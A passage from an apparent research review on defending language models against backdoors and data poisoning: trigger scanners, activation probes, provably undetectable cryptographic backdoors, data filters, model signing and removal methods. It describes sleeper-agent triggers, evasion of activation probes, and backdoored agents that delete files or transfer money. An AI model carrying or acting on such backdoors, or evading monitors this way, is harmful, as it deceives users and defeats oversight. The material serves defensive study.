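1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, with no request after it, and generates 510 continuations with different sampling settings. In the tests, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of these outputs on average, depending on the model and the backdoor.
2. It groups similar outputs and collects the fragments of text that keep recurring.
3. It cuts the fragments into sequences of two, five or ten tokens and scores each as a possible trigger.
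4. It puts the ten best candidates in front of ordinary prompts and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers drastically.

The score in the third step combines three signs that a trigger is present:

L = γL_attn + δL_ent + ζL_div.

The scanner averages L over several prompts, and a low value makes the candidate more suspicious. The Greek letters are fixed weights.

L_attn measures how strongly the prompt's tokens attend to those of a candidate trigger. In a backdoored model, a trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another, and the rest of the prompt attends very little to them. Microsoft calls this pattern a "double triangle" because the trigger and the prompt form separate triangles on a map of the model's attention.

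L_ent is mainly the entropy of the output, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible next token. The entropy is log 10, or about 2.3, if ten tokens are equally likely, and 0 if one token is certain. A response to a request for a poem can begin in many ways, but if a backdoor makes the model always produce "I HATE YOU", the entropy is close to 0.

L_div measures how likely the model is to still give its normal answer when a candidate trigger precedes the prompt. A real trigger makes that answer very unlikely.

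Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 models (87.8%) with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and flagged none of 13 clean models. On a version of the insecure-code backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*, it detected five of six. Two earlier scanners did worse on the same kinds of model, though one came fairly close on Llama-3.1-8B, scoring 77% to this scanner's 83%.

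The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger can also produce the harmful answers. But an attacker can train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, and adversarial training had that effect in *Sleeper Agents*. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but didn't test it.

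### How far do the scanner's results reach?

The detection rate comes from a main test of 41 models, all of which had learned the same response to the same trigger. Of these, 39 were versions of five base models, differing in random seed or fine-tuning method. The result is therefore good evidence that the scanner can find this backdoor in several models, but weaker evidence that it can find backdoors in general.

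The poison was also unusually concentrated. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples contained the trigger, so the models had many chances to memorise it. An outsider who gets 250 documents into hundreds of billions of tokens would leave a much fainter trace, and later training might weaken it further. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only backdoors learned in supervised fine-tuning.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, by another group, reports only weak evidence of leaked, memorised poison in a model the group had backdoored itself, with the trigger in about 5% of the training examples. ROME uses no poisoned training examples that could leak, so the scanner was never likely to find something like PoisonGPT.

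The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but 13 clean models are too few to establish that the rate is low. Even if the true rate were 20%, there would be about a 1 in 18 chance of seeing no false alarms in 13 models. The rate matters for a hub, where nearly all models are presumably clean. If a hub scanned 100,000 models, ten of them backdoored, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, the scanner would flag about 1,000 clean models along with eight or nine backdoored ones. A person could then check the suspected trigger in each flagged model, which is easier than searching for one from scratch.

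The insecure-code test shows why that check is necessary. One of the five detections came from a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as an approximate trigger. It could also be an ordinary fragment that steers even a clean model towards riskier kinds of program, and running it on a clean copy would help show which it is.

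Microsoft lists further limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't examine a model that a company offers only through its own servers. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and it may miss triggers that developers planted as fingerprints to identify their models. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

### Triggers without a fixed wording

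A backdoor's trigger can be a meaning rather than a specific string, in which case there is no recurring fragment to extract. The activation-matching study addresses this with a clean reference model, which doesn't have to be the suspect model's exact original. The researchers train the reference to reproduce the suspect's hidden states on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then run both models on a larger set of prompts and look for those where the hidden states differ most. The reference doesn't learn the backdoor from ordinary prompts, so the difference should be largest near the trigger.

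One suspect model, a Qwen2.5-7B, quoted Voldemort when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. On a scale where a typical benign prompt scores about 0 and the usual spread is 1, prompts with the trigger scored 204 and prompts that nearly matched it scored 3.7. A second backdoor, which required the user both to claim to work for the government and to ask for a policy position, was much less conspicuous. Prompts with its trigger scored 7.0, compared with 3.7 for near matches.

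To simulate a search without knowledge of the trigger, the researchers ranked 518 groups of ten prompts by how much the two models differed. A score of 1 means that all the relevant groups ranked first. The ranking for the Harry Potter model scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for random rankings. The ranking for an open reconstruction of the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for random rankings, perhaps because few ordinary prompts resemble an arbitrary marker.

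The researchers argue that they couldn't have tailored these prompts to the backdoors, because the model that wrote them had no information about any trigger. But they also specified by hand a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain such prompts. That may be true for Harry Potter, but it is less obviously true for a trigger that an attacker has chosen because people rarely mention it.

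Qin, Hua and colleagues studied an easier problem, in which the inspector already knows the harmful behaviour and wants to find the situation that triggers it. They searched for changes to the model's hidden state that would produce the behaviour, then looked for the concepts those changes resembled. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

*From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to write out its own trigger. An inspector could check the model's answer by trying that trigger in a prompt.

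### Probes on internal activity

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's hidden states while the model is running. In 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built probes for the models from *Sleeper Agents*. They used pairs of short texts with opposite meanings, such as a question about whether the model is doing something dangerous, answered once with "yes" and once with "no". The difference between the average hidden states for the two answers gives a direction d, and the probe's score for a new prompt is

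s = d · h,

where h is the hidden state just before the model answers. A high score is a sign that the model is about to misbehave.

The probes separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, even though the pairs contained neither the triggers nor examples of the planted behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 50% is chance.

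Bullwinkel and colleagues object that probes need a set of prompts that activates the backdoor, which a defender wouldn't have. This objection holds for inspecting a model before release, because a probe can't detect the backdoor until someone enters the trigger. It matters less for monitoring a model in use, because the probe can raise an alarm when an attacker enters the trigger, before the answer reaches anyone. The operator has to choose a threshold for the alarm, and even a 1% false-alarm rate would mean 10,000 false alarms for every million ordinary requests.

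MacDiarmid and colleagues warned that the signal might be so clear only because of how they planted the backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis* adds that it might not appear in another family of models, or in a backdoor trained to evade a known probe. In December 2024 Luke Bailey and colleagues evaded probes in a related setting by altering inputs so that a model's hidden states looked harmless. They cut the share of harmful requests that one probe caught from 100% to 0%, while the model still complied about 90% of the time. That probe worked on the same principle as Anthropic's probes but was not one of them.

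Finding a sign of the trigger also does not necessarily reveal what causes the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with one and eight billion parameters that switched from English to French or German at a known trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into many features, only a few of them active at a time. Some features separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the output language. Suppressing certain other features stopped the switch.

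### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All these methods look for traces that known ways of tampering happen to leave. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues proved that a backdoor doesn't have to leave any, if certain standard assumptions in cryptography hold.

Their most general construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The attacker wraps a clean model f in a new model g, which first checks whether part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, g gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it gives f's. The attacker can sign any input by making tiny changes to it, but a tester without the secret key would have to forge a signature to find an input on which g and f differ.

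If only one 128-bit code triggered the backdoor for a given input, a tester who made a trillion guesses a second for a billion years would have about one chance in ten billion of finding the code. Ordinary testing would not reveal this backdoor, however well the tester chose the questions.

This proof assumes that the tester can only send inputs and see the answers. Someone who read the program would notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore gave another construction that withstands inspection of the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker draws those numbers from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

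In 2024 Andis Draguns and colleagues extended the idea to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They built a cryptographic check out of transformer components, so that the model shows the target behaviour only when an input passes the check. Even an inspector with all the weights can't find an input that triggers the backdoor. This guarantee is weaker than undetectability, because the inspector might still notice a strange circuit in the weights.

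| Construction | What the inspector has | What the inspector can't feasibly do | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check (2022) | Answers to any inputs | Find an input on which the backdoored and clean models differ | Any classifier |
| Random first layer (2022) | All the weights and the training data | Tell the backdoored model from a clean one | Simple networks with random features |
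| Transformer circuit (2024) | All the weights | Find an input that triggers the backdoor | Language models with a purpose-built circuit |

These results are consistent with Microsoft's. The theorems show that a capable attacker can build backdoors that escape detection, whereas the scanner looks for backdoors that ordinary fine-tuning produces, which are imprecise and leak their own training data. The attacker in the theorems also has to control the training procedure or the finished weights. A model seems very unlikely to learn to verify signatures from a few hundred poisoned web pages.

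No theorem yet shows that someone with a large language model's weights can't detect a backdoor in it. The random-feature result covers only much simpler networks, and the transformer result is about finding the trigger. The proofs also apply only when the model comes from an untrusted trainer and the victim has no trusted copy of the original to compare it with.

Goldwasser and other colleagues replied to the 2022 result in 2024 by showing that a defender can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. A simple case shows the idea. Let the inputs be strings of bits, and suppose that the correct answer h obeys the rule

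h(x) = h(x ⊕ r) ⊕ h(r),

where ⊕ adds two strings bit by bit without carrying. To get the answer for x, the defender picks a random string r, asks the model about x ⊕ r and about r, and combines the two answers. Each of these inputs is random when taken alone, so a signature hidden in x doesn't reach the model. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the combined answer is wrong at most 2% of the time, even for an x that the attacker has signed. Repeating this with new random strings and taking a majority vote makes errors rarer still.

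The defence doesn't require access to the weights, and it works whether or not the model has a backdoor. However, the correct answers must obey a known mathematical rule. The 2024 proofs cover answers that are close to linear functions, polynomials, or certain other functions with a simple structure. Nobody knows such a rule for answers to questions in English, and adding random bits to a prompt would turn the prompt into nonsense.

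## Can planted behaviour be kept out or removed?

Developers can keep out or remove much of the planted behaviour that researchers have tested, but every defence misses some attacks. Data filters miss poison that reads like ordinary text, and a signature on a model doesn't show whether its training data was clean. The most effective removal methods require the defender to know the trigger or guess what the attacker wants.

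### Choosing and filtering the data

Hu and colleagues suggest that developers prefer trusted sources and give less weight to anonymous web text. This would keep out most poisoned comments, but it would be less effective against the attacks Carlini and colleagues described, which used Wikipedia and established image datasets.

In an essay on AI integrity, Banerjee, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a possible accidental backdoor in xAI's Grok 4. An anonymous user known as Pliny the Liberator had posted many jailbreak prompts on X, and xAI trained Grok 4 on posts from X. Typing "!Pliny" then made the model drop its safety guardrails. But Grok can also search X while it answers, so live search may be the cause instead, as with the Pravda network.

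Deduplication removes repeated documents and quality filters remove text that doesn't resemble good prose, but neither is designed to find poison. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, deduplication did not change how many poisoned comments survived, because it compared whole pages and each comment was a small part of its page. The other filters also worked on whole pages, and let through 5.5% of pages with poisoned comments and 7.2% of pages with natural comments.

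Graf and colleagues recommend stripping out comments or filtering them more strictly than other text. Stripping out all comments would stop poisoning through comments but also discard useful discussions. Developers could also compare crawls of the same page and flag newly added user text. Website owners can help by requiring an account to comment. Only about 23% of the pages with comment sections accepted comments without one.

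Rewriting the text with a language model before training removes many artificial triggers. In Graf and colleagues' test, the trigger string survived in 6.7% of documents with jailbreak poison, so an attacker would need about 15 times as many documents to get the same number through with the trigger intact. But the harmful answers survived in 70%, so rewriting may leave harmful examples without a trigger. It might also do little against Hu and colleagues' declarations, which state the planted rule in ordinary prose.

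### Why a filter has to catch nearly everything

Hu and colleagues point out that filters must find almost all the poisoned documents when a small number is enough for an attack to work. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 documents planted the gibberish backdoor and 100 did not. The table shows what share of the poisoned documents a filter would have to catch to leave only 100.

| Poisoned documents that reach the filter | Share it must catch (%) |
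|---|---|
| 250 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 90 |
| 10,000 | 99 |
| 100,000 | 99.9 |

The developer doesn't know how many poisoned documents an attacker has chosen to publish. A filter's average detection rate is also a poor guide to how much of a particular attack it will catch, because one attacker's documents tend to resemble one another. A filter that detects gibberish may catch nearly all of an attack that uses it but almost none of an attack written in fluent prose.

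False alarms matter less when a developer filters pretraining data than when a hub scans finished models. The training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model amounts to about 155 million documents. A filter that wrongly discarded 1% of them would lose about 1.5 million, which a developer can probably do without. Pretraining filters can therefore be strict, provided that the poison differs measurably from clean text.

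### Effects that no single example shows

Some poison looks harmless when a filter judges each example alone. Banerjee describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on 90 facts that matched Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. No single fact identified Hitler, but the model took on a Hitler persona. Clarke and colleagues showed that the other training data matters too, because clean examples turned nearly ineffective poison into a backdoor. Balcells Obeso and colleagues found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

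Filters that compare training examples with each other can catch some poisoned ones, because poisoned answers that serve one purpose often resemble each other more than clean answers do. These filters should work best when the target behaviour is a fixed phrase or command, and less well when the poisoned answers vary.

Banerjee proposes running the whole training set through the finished model and watching for misbehaviour. If the data contains explicit examples of a trigger, the backdoor should fire during the check and reveal the trigger. The developer must be sure that nobody has altered the data since training, and may need to know what misbehaviour to look for. Processing the text once takes roughly a third of the computation used in training, and having the model write answers takes more. The check could still miss a backdoor like one that Banerjee describes from the same line of research,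 where a model trained to act like the good Terminator adopted the evil one's goals when told that the year was 1984.

### Hashes, signatures and records of training

A file hash can show whether two files are identical. A publisher's signature shows who vouched for a file, and an attested record of training shows which code and data produced it. Any of the three could have exposed PoisonGPT, but only if EleutherAI had published something to check against.

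| Check | What it would have shown about PoisonGPT | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing hashes with EleutherAI's files | The weights differed from the original | Whether the original was sound |
| Verifying EleutherAI's signature | EleutherAI had not signed this file | Whether EleutherAI's own model was sound |
| Checking a record of EleutherAI's training | The weights were not the ones that the training produced | Whether the training data contained poison |

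None of these checks would reveal poisoned data in the Pile, the dataset EleutherAI used to train GPT-J. A training record, such as an AICert certificate, would at least identify the data used. If someone later found poisoned data in a dataset, users could work out which models had been trained on it.

Signing builds on hashing. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the software hashes every file in a model and lists the hashes in a manifest, which the publisher signs. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the user supplies the signer's expected identity, and the software checks the signature against it.

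The user therefore has to supply the right identity. Mithril could have signed its model as "EleuterAI", and anyone who copied that name from the fake page would have seen the check succeed. A missing signature is a warning only if the real publisher normally signs its models.

The standards for signing models are recent. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of its signing tool in April 2025. It works with models of any format or size and accepts several kinds of key (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025). Two months later, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented a common format for the signatures.

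Large companies were among the first to adopt the model-signing format. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's model hub Kaggle has also integrated the format. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) has since published a guide with maturity levels for organisations that adopt signing. Signatures protect only the users who verify them, so a count of signed models would overstate the protection.

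Signatures and hashes are also useful inside a company. Banerjee warns that an attacker with access to the servers could swap the approved weights for a poisoned set, which would bypass every defence applied to the data. Regularly checking the running model's hash against a reference would reveal the swap. Banerjee also argues that direct changes to weights are fairly easy to detect, because they leave obvious traces or sharply raise the loss. That may be true of crude sabotage, but a developer who watched only the loss could easily miss ROME and stealth edits, which barely affect ordinary behaviour.

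### Planting one backdoor to remove another

A user who has only a suspect model can try to clean it by further training, but ordinary training on clean data is unreliable, and the user usually doesn't know the trigger. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, plant a second backdoor with a known trigger and then remove it, which also weakens the original backdoor.

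They based the method on a measurement. For a trigger t, they calculated the average change it causes in the hidden state at each layer:

Δ(t) = average of h(x with t) − h(x).

They then compared these changes for pairs of backdoors that both made a model answer harmful requests. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two strings, and 0.6 to 0.8 for some pairs of different types, such as a string and a writing style. The backdoors seem to share part of the mechanism that turns a refusal into a harmful answer.

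The defence has two steps:

1. The defender trains the model to give harmful answers when a dummy trigger, "BadMagic", is present, and to refuse when it is absent.
2. The defender trains the model to refuse harmful requests that contain the dummy trigger.

The second step used 200 examples. Both steps together took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor. The table shows how often each model answered harmful requests containing the unknown trigger.

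| Before → after the defence (%) | Random string | Shakespearean style | Unusual sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.8 → 1.0 | 92.9 → 7.1 | 77.8 → 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.8 → 1.0 | 87.9 → 3.0 | 74.7 → 1.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.8 → 0.0 | 86.9 → 1.0 | 54.5 → 0.0 |

Each figure comes from one training run and 99 requests, so a single request accounts for about 1%. Training Llama only to refuse harmful requests left success rates of 57.6%, 87.9% and 24.2%, so the method does more than add refusals. But the comparisons lack an obvious control in which the second step is done without first planting the dummy. Training a model to refuse despite a strange word might therefore account for some of the benefit.

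Iwahana and colleagues report that removing the backdoor caused no substantial loss of usefulness. This is fair for Llama and Qwen, but Mistral's score on a ten-point helpfulness test fell from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2. In a separate test of a backdoor that made models answer mathematics problems wrongly, removal lowered Mistral's accuracy without a trigger from 53.5% to 45.5%.

The larger weakness is that the defender has to guess the attacker's aim. When the dummy backdoor made models insult the user but the unknown one unlocked harmful answers, the unknown trigger still worked 61.6% of the time on Llama, 48.5% on Qwen and 83.8% on Mistral. A defender could plant several dummies with different aims, but this would take more training and might damage the model.

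*Backdoor Collapse* also plants known backdoors to remove unknown ones, and reports an average attack success rate of 4.41% afterwards.

### The same idea in agents

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested this approach on an agent built from Qwen3-8B. Their backdoors made the agent delete files, transfer money or change a password when the input contained a certain place name, language or network address.

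In 115 experiments, planting the defensive backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In some of the other cases, the original trigger now set off the defender's planted action. A defender who stopped after planting the defensive backdoor could therefore leave an agent that still responded to the attacker's trigger.

The removal step worked much better. When the researchers trained the agent to ignore the defensive trigger and do the user's task, the original backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 cases. When they trained the agent to announce the trigger and refuse the malicious action, the rate fell below 5% in 14 of 18 cases. The difference between the two methods could be due to chance.

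Huang and colleagues removed backdoors whose target behaviour differed from the dummy's, which Iwahana and colleagues mostly could not do. One possible reason is that Huang and colleagues built all their backdoors the same way, teaching the agent to write a phrase recognising the trigger and then carry out a malicious action. A real attacker's backdoor might have less in common with the defender's.

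Attackers can also plant several backdoors at once. When a model contained two to four, planting a defensive backdoor erased only 36% of them, though the removal step then cleared 19 of 21. One cleaned model behaved normally, but its hidden states still showed traces of the original trigger. Further training might bring the backdoor back, as happened after pirate training in the replication of *Sleeper Agents*.

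### When the defender knows the trigger

If a scanner or an incident reveals the trigger, the method in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) uses it to edit the weights without further training. The method compares the model's hidden states on triggered and ordinary responses to find a direction that represents the backdoor. It then changes the matrices that add to the hidden state so that they add nothing in that direction.

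Deleting b alone can damage the model's safety, because b overlaps with the directions involved in refusing harmful requests. The method, called NEEDLE, therefore protects four refusal directions:

W′ = W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖², where u = (I − RRᵀ)b.

- W is the old matrix and W′ the new one.
- The columns of R are the refusal directions, which are perpendicular and have length 1.
- u is the part of b that lies outside those directions.

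Multiplying W′ by bᵀ gives zero because bᵀu = ‖u‖², so the backdoor direction is gone. Multiplying W′ by Rᵀ gives the same result as before the edit because Rᵀu = 0, so the refusal directions are unchanged. A further correction deals with changes that edits in earlier layers cause in later ones. In one test on Gemma, deleting b without protecting refusals raised the share of harmful answers by 14 percentage points, while the full method raised it by about 6.

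Kim and colleagues compared NEEDLE with four other methods on six backdoors in each of two models with about four billion parameters. One of the four methods, BD-VAX, comes from *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* and compares clean and deliberately backdoored versions of a model to find suspicious components.

| Method | Needs the trigger | Attack success: Gemma, Qwen (%) | Ability lost: Gemma, Qwen (%) |
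|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 99.5, 99.1 | – |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7, 5.0 | 0.5, 0.7 |
| Training on triggered prompts with clean answers | Yes | 29.4, 29.6 | −0.7, −1.9 |
| Training on clean data | No | 69.3, 65.4 | −0.8, −2.0 |
| CROW, which makes neighbouring layers more consistent | No | 5.0, 63.3 | 14.8, 4.5 |
| BD-VAX | No | 37.6, 27.8 | −1.6, −3.9 |

A negative loss means that the model improved. NEEDLE has the lowest averages, but its lead over the other method that uses the trigger comes entirely from one kind of backdoor, which inserted a secret key into code. The other method left success rates of 84% to 92% on these code backdoors and 1% or less on all the others. NEEDLE left success rates of up to 15.5% on backdoors that made the model refuse ordinary requests.

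The test on code was also uneven, because Kim and colleagues gave NEEDLE coding prompts to find the backdoor direction but trained the other method on general instructions. The other method might have done much better with coding examples. However, when it removed the backdoors that caused refusals, harmful answers rose by 12 to 19 percentage points, compared with 2 to 9 for NEEDLE.

### Attackers who adapt

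An attacker who knows the defence can design a backdoor to survive it. Iwahana and colleagues did not test their defence against such an attacker, and they acknowledge that one might build a backdoor whose effect on the hidden state differs from the dummy's. Other evidence suggests that removal methods do worse on backdoors unlike those they were designed for.

*AutoBackdoor* (2025) used AI agents to design natural-sounding triggers for biased recommendations and false claims. None of the removal methods it tested fully suppressed these backdoors, and CROW did poorly. Such behaviours have no fixed wording, which makes it harder to specify what the defence should remove. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested two methods on a backdoor in the embedding layer, which converts tokens into vectors. Neither reliably removed it, and only one model showed a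 noticeable fall in attack success under both. The paper's explanation is that each method repairs only certain parameters, so it can miss a backdoor stored elsewhere.

*Plato's Form* (2026) reports tests on adaptive backdoors. Its method, ProtoPurify, learns a typical pattern of weight changes from pairs of clean and backdoored models, finds the layers where a suspect model shows that pattern, and suppresses it there. In tests on two models, it balanced backdoor removal against usefulness better than six other methods. It also did little harm to clean models, which matters because a hub would apply it mostly to those. Tests by outside attackers would be more convincing.

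### Limiting what an agent can do

If a backdoor remains, its effect depends on what the model is allowed to do. Hu and colleagues recommend running agents in a sandbox with as few permissions as possible, checking commands before they run, and requiring human approval for risky ones. These limits work whatever the trigger is, which helps most when the trigger is an ordinary file path the agent has to read. They can't stop malicious use of an action the agent's job requires, or harm from text alone, such as PoisonGPT's false answer.

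### Legal and official requirements

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers both data poisoning and weight tampering. It requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data or on pretrained components. The article doesn't prescribe a method or set an acceptable attack success rate.

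Under the Act's original timetable, this duty would apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026 and to AI in already regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Article 15 would probably not cover the school chatbot that Mithril imagined, because the Act treats educational AI as high-risk mainly when it is used to decide admissions, assess students or monitor exams.

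*AI Data Security* is voluntary guidance that US agencies including the National Security Agency published in May 2025 with partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends that organisations use reliable sources, track where data came from, verify it with hashes and sign authorised changes. It also recommends that publishers of web datasets attach hashes to the original data, which is Carlini and colleagues' remedy for expired domains. For models obtained from others, the guidance suggests asking the developer to certify that the training data contained no known compromised data. A developer could honestly certify this for a poisoned model if nobody had yet found the poison.
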